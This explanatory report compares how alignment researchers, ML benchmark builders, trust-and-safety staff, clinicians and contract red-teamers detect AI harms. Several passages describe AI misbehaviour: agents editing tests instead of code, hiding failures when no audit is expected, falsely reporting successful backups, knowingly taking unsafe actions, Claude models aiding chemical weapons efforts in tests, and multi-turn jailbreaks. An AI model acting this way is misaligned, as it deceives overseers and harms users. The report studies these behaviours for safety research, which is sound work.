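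*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the essay's seven principles. They include that no model should check its own work, that every important action should leave a record nobody can alter, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. Microsoft had already given security chiefs a simpler version of the idea in March, in *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), which recommends thinking of an AI system as a very new, very junior person and deciding when that person would have to stop and check with someone.

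For example, a company might let an agent that handles its invoices pay known suppliers up to £500 per payment and send everything else to a human. An attacker could hijack the agent with hidden text, the agent could misread an invoice, or it could have learned to put clearing the queue above all else. In each case, it can't pay out more than £500 at a time. The company gets this protection without having to work out what went wrong inside the model, which nobody can yet do reliably.

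The comparison with human insiders is weaker on speed. A clerk might make 50 payments a day, but an agent that made 1,000 in a minute could lose £500,000 before anyone noticed, so the company also needs a limit on the total amount paid. Being able to shut the agent down helps only if someone notices the problem and knows how to do it. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether it had a documented process for shutting one down.

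Containment also does little to prevent harm that a model can do within its permissions. A coding agent must be able to change code, and some of its changes could be subtly bad. Nadella's answer is to have different models check each other. If two models each miss 10% of bad changes, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same ones. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the true figure may be well above 1%.

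Nadella's essay sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and discusses what companies can do in the meantime. That is sensible for a business that buys a model and can replace it. But a frontier company has to find out why its model behaved badly, because otherwise the next version may do the same thing with more access. Microsoft also sells AI to businesses, so it benefits if they believe they can safely use models they don't trust.

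The insider comparison hardly helps with bias and emotional dependence. A hiring tool can be biased when all it is allowed to do is rank candidates, and a companion chatbot can make someone dependent just by replying. Nadella's records could help someone prove the harm afterwards, but only if they thought to compare women's scores with men's, or to count the nights when a user stayed up talking until three.

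## What do machine learning researchers look for, and what do they tend to miss?

Machine learning researchers look for failures they can reproduce in a model and count. Most treat safety as a test score. Alignment researchers usually have the same technical training, but they also ask what a more capable model might do if it had learned the wrong goal. Both groups are more likely to miss harm that depends on who the user is, builds up over months of conversation, or results from what an organisation does with a model's answers.

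### Two cultures with the same training

A mainstream researcher who wants a safer chatbot usually starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The researcher tests the model, changes its training, tests it again, and publishes the method if the score improves. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found serious technical and conceptual shortcomings. They advise designers to work out what they can and can't measure, and to borrow methods from older kinds of risk management.

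An alignment researcher would find a good score less reassuring. A model could answer every question well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because it has learned what testers like to see. The two kinds of model would get the same score but might behave very differently once they had more power or nobody was checking. To tell them apart, the researcher might give a coding agent a program that fails its tests, let it edit the tests, and count how often it changes them instead of the program.

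Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this worry to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Such a danger comes from the machine's abilities, whatever its users do, which may be one reason alignment researchers pay so little attention to users. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field that arose to confront the prospect of extinction and whose researchers often forecast what future systems will be able to do.

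The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simpler definition: any research that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. For example, a study of biased hiring software would fit the definition, but many people would call it AI ethics, the research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability and present-day harm. Outsiders often don't know about the split. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were more or less synonymous until he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022. He then learned that the two communities "despise each other" (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

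### How a worry becomes a number

Suppose a researcher worries that a chatbot could help someone poison a neighbour. The researcher writes 500 harmful requests, sends them to the model, and has people or another model judge the answers. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is called the "attack success rate". If 50 requests succeed at first and 10 succeed after retraining, the rate has fallen from 10% to 2%, and the researcher has a result worth publishing.

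But the success rate counts all 500 requests equally. The 40 that the retraining blocked might have asked for facts in any library book, while one of the 10 that still succeed produces the only recipe that works. The danger would then have hardly changed. The rate also doesn't measure whether the person asking could get the ingredients, or whether anyone would notice in time.

Alignment researchers worry about behaviour that may not have happened yet, so they have to create situations where it could occur. If they suspect that agents hide their mistakes, they can build a simulated office, arrange for a task to go wrong, and count the reports that leave the failure out. They might also tell the agent in half of the runs that an auditor will read its logs. If the agent omitted the failure in 10% of those runs and 30% of the others, they would have evidence that it hides failures less often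 when it expects an audit, which ordinary office reports could not show. They would still not know how the agent would behave in a real office, where a colleague might ask how the task went.

Researchers can also measure bias, for example by giving a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. This tests the model well, but it doesn't show whether recruiters follow the scores or whether a rejected applicant can appeal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that company researchers increasingly treat bias as a part of the model's personality that they should correct before release, and less as a statistical problem to look for when the model is in use.

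Emotional dependence is the hardest to measure. A researcher could count the replies that discourage a lonely user from seeing friends, but a user could already be dependent without having received any.

### The people who build red-teaming datasets

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on interviews with 22 researchers. Twelve had created their own sets of harmful prompts, and ten had reused existing ones.

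The people who reused datasets mostly used someone else's list of harms. Two popular sources were BeaverTails, which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories, and AdvBench, which contains 500 prompts. Interviewees complained that many entries in both were the same request in slightly different words. They also chose which entries to use. One took mainly requests for illegal advice, which seemed more important and "straightforward" than fake news about celebrities.

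The people who started from scratch had more freedom, but often chose categories from published lists. A team studying stigma asked people for examples, read papers, and kept the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A doctoral student in Spain fixed 22 categories before testing began. An engineer in South Korea collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards. Sorting afterwards is more likely to reveal unexpected harms, but it makes models harder to compare than fixed categories do.

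Many of the reasons for these choices had little to do with which harms were worst. Some interviewees had few datasets to choose from, and others wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, too many for people to read, so software had to judge them. Another, with a machine learning background, disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology.

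Nineteen of the 22 interviewees tested only single messages. A model that refuses a direct question about building a bomb may still give the instructions bit by bit in a longer conversation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites research in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns. The interviewees also tended to assess risk for a generic user, without separate tests for groups such as children or older people.

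None of them had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. One said only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Without that check, a researcher might record an attack as successful when the model has written nonsense. Several security workers would consider such a report a waste.

The interviewees had noticed some gaps in their datasets. One didn't know whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. Another had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would damage his eyes. It answered in English with a sarcastic warning about blindness, but in Chinese it told him not to worry and to keep using the phone. These researchers saw that harm depends on law and culture, but they had no easy way to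 account for this in their usual metrics.

The interviewers argue that people's disciplinary training shaped how they understood red teaming. Twenty of the 22 interviewees described it as a search through a huge space of possible prompts, an approach the interviewers associate with reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward). The other two treated it as detecting bad content, much as language researchers classify hate speech. But only four interviewees gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise, while 14 named language models or language processing, so at least 12 language specialists described red teaming as a search. They may have learned this view from other red-teaming papers, in which case their current field influenced them more than their earlier training.

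All four researchers on the study trained in human-computer interaction, the field concerned with how people use technology, and they discuss their backgrounds openly. Two conducted the interviews, and the other two brought expertise in online safety, particularly risks to young people. With these backgrounds, it is not surprising that they noticed that context and children were missing. They excluded datasets about security exploits and computer code and interviewed few people from industry, so the study is weak evidence about the company teams that test agents.

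### The community around alignment research

Alignment researchers share a technical education, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community" that also shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Many members also belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

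Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and takes a job building language models. On the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said the people her team studied came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They had often read the same few books, and posted research on forums without peer review because they felt the work was urgent.

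A person in this position has several reasons to share their colleagues' worries. The books explain why a misaligned system could be catastrophic, career advisers recommend jobs that address that risk, and funders pay for the research. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism of the field is more credible than its praise.

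Some researchers accept AI safety funding without sharing the funder's beliefs. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which later went bankrupt, had a charitable fund that supported this research. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used its grants to buy time away from teaching and had not looked into the fund's ideas. Funding may therefore affect which topics researchers study before it affects which risks worry them, if it affects their worries at all.

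*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but there was more opposition to such views than expected. The sample is too small to show how common that opposition is.

Ahmed also criticizes the community she studies, and has called many of its fears speculative. Her team began its research in 2022, when the field was much smaller, so the findings may describe early members better than the hundreds who have since joined through fellowships.

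*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the team's findings as a warning about a small group that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their methods and share their materials publicly so outsiders can challenge their claims. Some researchers would see this as a luxury. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in frontier AI research. The AI professor David Krueger has heard a less flattering explanation from researchers outside universities, who say everyone they want to talk to already works with them.

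Company review can also affect what researchers choose to study, so a company's published research can be a poor guide to what its researchers worry about. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications as part of a large review process. The employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to start.

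### How seldom safety and ethics researchers write together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 down to 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) matched both.

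They then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, compared with the roughly 50% expected if safety-only and ethics-only authors chose collaborators at random.

The 83.1% figure, though, seems to leave out about half of the authors. Roytburg and Miller classify 27% of the 4,564 as purely safety, 22% as purely ethics and 51% as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own camp. Those two percentages give exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration with a mixed author is excluded. So the figure describes specialists and doesn't mean that four in five of all collaborations stay on one side.

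Some authors in the mixed group may not really work on both ethics and safety. "Transparency" counts as an ethics keyword and "interpretability" as a safety keyword, so a single technical paper about looking inside a model could use both words and put a researcher in the group.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people with a co-author in common are two steps apart. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

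| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, 16.9% of the cross-camp pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels made no difference. But pairs of ethics authors were connected even less often, at 15.0%. Part of the distance between the camps therefore comes from how loosely ethics researchers are connected to each other.

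Roytburg and Miller warn that the safety and ethics camps depend on a few people to connect them. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Prolific authors are important links in almost any research network, and the split between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

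*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and found that some risks appeared almost entirely in one group. Ethics researchers studied people with no way to appeal an automated decision, the use of algorithms to manage workers, and data collection without consent. Safety researchers studied agents that tamper with their own rewards, AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

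Ethics and safety researchers both wrote about unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, though often with different aims. An ethics researcher might want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could act on, while a safety researcher might want one that helps engineers control the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two literatures had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers, though they caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. One person did the final sorting of topics using only titles and abstracts, so the finer distinctions are less certain than the broad pattern.

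### Too easy to measure, or too speculative?

Critics accuse machine learning researchers of studying whatever is easy to measure and of studying disasters that may never happen, though the two complaints are mostly about different people. A benchmark builder may test thousands of prompts without considering who would type them, and an alignment researcher may spend a year studying a failure that no current model is known to have.

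The complaint about measurement has reasonable support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that only about 15% to 35% of papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with problems after release. The range is wide partly because two AI models classified the papers. Even at the upper figure, about two-thirds of the papers dealt mainly with what happens before release.

The complaint about speculation fits alignment research better than safety research as a whole. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, safety papers most often dealt with fairly ordinary problems, such as poor modelling choices, flawed benchmarks and systems that work only on the data they learned from. Critics of the more speculative work argue that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, often members of marginalised groups. Some engineers object instead to ethics research,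 saying they can't tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model.

Worried researchers may also see what they expect to see. A paper quoted in Transformer compares studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language from 50 years ago. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk, but argues that a small, close-knit group of people who already expect powerful AI soon may read too much into odd behaviour.

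Alignment researchers can reply that nobody will complain about some failures until it is too late. Complaints work when people know that something has harmed them, can trace it to the model, and can recover. An agent assigned to back up a hospital's records every night might report success even though the backups are failing. The hospital would have no reason to complain until it needed the records. Researchers who want to prevent this have to create the situation themselves, even if critics call it artificial.

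Recent tests of AI agents give this reply some support. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. Several research teams, including one in 2026, had found agents that recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway. A customer's complaint might have revealed the action, but probably not that the agent had recognised the danger. This affects the remedy, because developers can teach an agent that deleting a file is dangerous, but if it already recognises that, they need to change how it acts. Adding safety instructions to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% across four benchmarks.

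Some of the benchmark teams also found early signs that more capable models misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack. Alignment researchers have predicted roughly this, and people who waited for complaints about today's models would have had little reason to look for it.

These results are much weaker evidence that the agents had the wrong goals. A model can write "this is risky" because such warnings are common in its training text, without the warning affecting what it does next. Thirty-four of the 40 benchmarks also ran in sandboxes, closed test environments with no real consequences, so an agent may have treated the task as an exercise. The teams reached similar conclusions using different methods, which makes a fluke less likely, but a flaw shared by most sandboxes could still mislead them all.

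The benchmarks also don't address the complaint about missing users. Twenty-eight used fixed scoring rules, which can detect that an agent sent a forbidden email but not that it sent a permitted one to a grieving customer at a very bad time. Twenty-four measured only safety, so an agent that refused every task might score very well on them despite being useless to users.

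## What do trust and safety staff and subject specialists look for, and what do they tend to miss?

Trust and safety staff look for harm in the behaviour of real users, such as scams, harassment and child exploitation. They are more likely to miss a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, a harm that nobody reports, or a fault inside the model. Subject specialists can tell whether an answer is dangerous or badly wrong in their field, but they may know little about how people use chatbots. Companies also rely on contract testers, who have little control over what happens to their findings.

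### The trust and safety cycle

To deal with romance scams, a platform's trust and safety team first writes a policy that defines a scam, then sorts scams into types, because a fake lover and a fake investment adviser leave different evidence. Software and user reports flag suspicious accounts. A moderator or a program decides whether to do nothing, warn the user, remove a post or close the account. Users can appeal, and a run of successful appeals may lead the team to rewrite the policy. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's training outline, *Trust & Safety Curriculum Overview*, covers these steps along with quality checks, public reporting and work with the police.

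The team also has to find out how much abuse is left, which is harder than counting what it removed. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its software found more than 97% before anyone flagged it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. But that percentage leaves out hate speech that neither software nor users found. Facebook therefore calls prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, its most important measure. Facebook (2019) explained that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. Meta's *Precision* describes another measure, the share of content the company acted against that had broken the rules.

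Suppose 1,000 scam posts appear on a platform in a day. The company removes 500 posts, 450 of which are scams. Its software was first to find 480 of the 500. The company can report that its software was first to find 96% of the posts it removed and that 90% of its removals were correct, yet 550 scams are still up. If people viewed scams 20,000 times that day, out of 10 million total views, the prevalence of scams is 0.2%.

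If 0.2% of views were of a scam, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 20 of them, and only one if the prevalence were 0.01%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Pinterest, where violations are often rare and human labelling is costly, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They use machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it.

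The categories matter as much as the numbers, because a harm without a category may have no review queue and nobody to count it. In *Priorities and exclusions within Trust and Safety industry standards*, Hallinan, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used the professional association's list of abuse types to examine the rules of 12 platforms. They point out that researchers know little about how the profession's growth affects moderation.

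### What platform experience adds

The analyst described in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) mostly runs this cycle for child sexual abuse material. The analyst manages review queues, writes decision trees, trains and checks the partners who review content, and coordinates reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. Anthropic prefers applicants who have used hash-matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Newly generated images and newly written stories have no known fingerprints, so an AI company has to depend more on classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) and human judgement.

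Platform staff also learn to look at an account's history, which can reveal abuse that a benchmark of single prompts would miss. Someone who asks a chatbot for an affectionate good-morning message has done nothing wrong. If they ask for 40 versions addressed to 40 different people, and later want help explaining a sudden hospital bill, a fraud investigator will suspect a romance scam. Harassment can also be hard to recognize from a single message, since one rude message may break no rule but 200 from new accounts can drive someone offline.

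*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, compares AI testing with the early years of content moderation. Both deal with violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Many social networks first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. The researchers worry that AI companies will repeat this mistake. Their essay draws on earlier research rather than a new study of red teams, but the history gives AI companies a good reason to consult people who have already worked on these problems.

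### Character.AI

Character.AI built a service where people talk to fictional characters played by a language model. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that a chatbot had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had offered children a dangerous product.

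An experienced trust and safety worker would have expected much of this, because teenagers join services meant for adults and lie about their age, some users of any large service will mention suicide, and sexual exploitation is known to happen in long private conversations. Nobody needs a theory of artificial intelligence to ask how the company checks ages, whether it allows romantic role play with minors, or what happens when a child mentions self-harm.

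Character.AI added several protections only after Setzer's death. By October 2024 it had a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. It also said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months, though other employees may have done some of that work before. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

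The harm was foreseeable, but more trust and safety staff might not have prevented it. Social networks with large safety departments have also faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. A pop-up appears when a user types particular phrases, and a child who is slowly withdrawing from friends may never type them. OpenAI says it is a difficult, long-term challenge to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signals can be subtle and spread across otherwise ordinary messages.

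### Catastrophes and silent failures

Prevalence is a poor guide to a harm that could kill thousands of people but has never happened. If one conversation in a billion gave someone workable help with a biological weapon, a random sample of a million conversations would have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The user wouldn't report the conversation because they got the help they wanted.

Developers therefore need to test for such failures. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that new evaluations at Anthropic found its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supporting chemical weapons efforts "in small ways" during certain tests where the model operated a computer.

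Gaps in enforcement can also go unreported. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. A contractor who never asked about pathogens could not have noticed that a filter was missing.

Trust and safety staff also mainly see what a model does, which may not reveal why. If an agent deletes a customer's files, an analyst can classify the incident and an engineer can block the command. But neither will learn from this whether the agent recognised the action as unsafe, something alignment researchers try to test.

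Trust and safety staff have spent years dealing with opponents who coordinate and adapt. Spammers misspell banned words, and people who run influence operations open new accounts after a platform closes the old ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) refers to a separate Adversarial Threat Report published in March. Platforms also give some rare harms priority because they are so severe. For example, a team that finds one image of child abuse acts on it even if such images are rare on the platform.

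Enforcement can catch rare, serious misuse when a company looks for it, as some of Anthropic's recent work shows. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) describes a report the company published in September 2026 on eight months of misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) adds that the people Anthropic blocked included scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". But "could support" means some of that use may have been legitimate research, and Anthropic can't list the cases it missed.

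Companies also combine the two kinds of work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* describes a team that deals with risks ranging from everyday trust and safety problems to catastrophic scenarios. Platform experience helps least with dangers where a single failure would be catastrophic, because teams gain that experience from repeated attempts, such as those of spammers who adapt and return.

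### Weapons specialists

A generalist can tell that an answer about explosives sounds alarming, but a specialist can also judge whether the instructions would work and whether they include the step where most amateurs fail.

Anthropic has advertised for several such specialists in 2026. In March, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and that OpenAI had a similar job. Anthropic's applicants needed at least five years' experience and knowledge of dirty bombs, according to B2B News' *Anthropic hires weapons expert to block AI misuse* (2026). Anthropic advertised for nuclear analysts in July and for a conventional weapons policy manager in September. The September job covers every class of weapon, including those that select and attack targets without human authorisation,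 according to Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026).

The conventional weapons manager has to decide what to allow in dual-use work, where the same knowledge can serve civilian engineering or a weapon. Code that keeps a drone on course in strong wind could help a farmer survey crops or someone attack a building. A specialist is more likely to know which follow-up requests make sense for a farm.

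Specialists also know which parts of a weapon are hard to make or obtain. Anthropic prefers nuclear analysts who understand enrichment, how someone might acquire the material, and the routes to a finished device. Without that knowledge, an analyst might suspend a student who asks how an atomic bomb works and ignore a dull question about licences for radioactive sources. Anthropic requires platform experience but not this expertise, perhaps because it seems easier to teach a physicist about weapons than to teach them to make quick, defensible decisions about users.

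Hiring a specialist for each hazard could lead each one to overstate the danger they were hired to study. An analyst with "nuclear" in their job title has more to gain from finding a nuclear threat than from telling managers they worry too much about it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company names the exact harm in its job titles to recruit the right candidates. Those titles probably also attract people who already think the harm is important.

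Nobody appears to have measured whether specialists at AI companies exaggerate the risks in their own fields. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named biological attacks as the most worrying form of misuse in a January 2026 essay. A large biology team at Anthropic would therefore not show that biologists had persuaded the company to prioritize biological risks.

Expertise can also make a danger look smaller. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a background in nuclear safety. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a nuclear filter is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is stronger for secret information than for public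 facts that a model could help an amateur find and combine.

digit.fyi quotes Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher and broadcaster, asking whether it is ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons. A specialist who explains a weapon in detail to test a filter could create a record for someone to steal. Companies can reduce that risk by restricting who sees the tests, but outsiders then have a harder time checking the specialists' judgement.

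### Clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. These clinicians wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the model's replies, or advised on the general approach. Much of OpenAI's process will look familiar to trust and safety staff. The company defined the harms, measured them, checked its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and measured again. It also wrote what it calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad replies.

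The table gives OpenAI's estimates for three kinds of conversation. The clinicians compared a new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, while automated tests compared the new version with the previous GPT-5.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
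| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

A rate of 0.15% means 1,500 people in every million weekly users, and finding them is difficult. Suppose a detector for psychosis or mania is right 99% of the time, both for people who show signs and for people who don't. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 693 of the 700 who show signs and wrongly flag 9,993 others. Only about 6% of the people it flagged would show signs, so a company that automatically contacted their families would do a lot of harm.

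Clinicians can recognise problems that a generalist might miss, such as a reply that comforts a frightened user by accepting a delusion. But when clinicians judged whether replies were desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If a company relied on one clinician, a second would disagree with about one judgement in four.

Chance could account for much of that agreement, because two people who each called half the replies desirable at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians got 42% to 54% of the way from that 50% to perfect agreement. Some of their disagreement may come from differences between professions or countries, since OpenAI drew them from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries. The figure therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much members of one profession differ.

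Clinicians could disagree about many individual replies and still tend to prefer the new model, so their disagreement doesn't cancel the improvement they found. The disagreement matters more for the automated scores, which measure how well replies follow OpenAI's taxonomies. A score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of clinicians would approve, or that 92% of distressed users get a good reply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the tests were deliberately hard and that their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

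Clinical knowledge may also transfer badly to a chatbot. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an engineer who worked on an AI therapy service in China. Psychologists had advised his team, but users became confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them standard psychological questionnaires. The team shortened the questionnaires because users were impatient with long ones. The psychologists did not know from clinical work how long people would keep answering a chatbot's questions. The shorter versions might miss symptoms that the originals would catch.

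### Contract testers

Gillespie and colleagues describe how companies can use outside testers without employing them permanently. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4, most of them from cybersecurity or trust and safety. For an early project, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Some outside experts receive free use of a model, job opportunities or prestige instead of money.

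Some organisers warn testers about disturbing material and let them take breaks, choose topics or opt out. Gillespie and colleagues think permanent employees may not be able to turn down a request, even though they have more job security than contractors. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers often do this work alone and that platforms give them few built-in ways to anticipate or avoid upsetting tasks. Workers, task designers and platforms also disagree about how to describe the risks. A label such as "sensitive content" could mean swearing or a detailed account of torture, and someone who needs the money may accept the task without knowing which.

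Testers may never learn whether anyone fixed the problems they found. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many findings lead to fixes. Zhang and colleagues say that non-disclosure agreements often hide this testing from outsiders.

The clearest accounts of ignored findings come from China, where Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in testing generative AI. Two of them worked for outsourcing firms. One said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. The other's team paused a weather prediction system's sensors and created false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might be useful for social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop.

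Two testers are too few to show how common this is, and contracts in other countries may give testers more protection. But 11 interviewees said that testing began only after engineers had built the software. Any company that tests so late has a reason to dislike serious findings, because they force it to choose between making expensive changes and releasing the software with a known flaw. Hiring testers from more occupations wouldn't remove that reason.

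Red teaming can also affect testers' mental health. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call it "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. A moderator usually reviews something another person made, but a red teamer may have to imagine being a child abuser, coax the model into helping, record the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues warn of moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people act against their moral beliefs. They cite earlier interviews in which red teamers described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep.

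Pendse and colleagues base part of their argument on comparisons with other jobs and with experiments. In one experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The reaction was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, as many AI testers do. Pendse and colleagues also report that Anthropic's crowdworkers felt positive about their tasks, so the harm is not universal and could depend on the topic, the length of the work and whether people can stop.

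There is better evidence on content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) used diagnostic interviews by trained assessors and concluded that some moderators may be at heightened risk of mental health problems, but it did not claim that the job causes them. It suggests that red teamers could face a similar risk. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studies people who test models for prejudice against their own group, and notes that psychological research on red teamers is limited. These testers may recognise insults that others miss, but they are also the targets of those insults.

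Most of the organisations Ren and colleagues studied offered no formal psychological support. Companies may also distribute the worst work unevenly. At one Chinese company, men who objected to reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and women gradually took over the task. This account comes mainly from one female tester, so it doesn't establish a general pattern.

Pendse and colleagues propose protecting testers with practices from other occupations. Actors use routines to step out of a disturbing role, and testers could similarly keep a separate computer profile for testing and discuss the work with colleagues afterwards. Managers could vary the topics they assign, as some social work managers do with cases. Free counselling may not be enough. Organisers of a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, called the event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists,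 but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who need help don't always ask for it.

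## What do surveys find when different groups are asked the same questions?

In one survey, AI safety researchers took catastrophic risk much more seriously than other people who work on AI, but the survey seems to have included only seven safety researchers. In another, technical, social and policy researchers working on AI risk rated the size of several dangers similarly but disagreed about how to study them. Neither survey recorded what people did before their present work, and no published survey appears to sort company safety staff by former occupation.

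### Safety researchers, academics and industry staff

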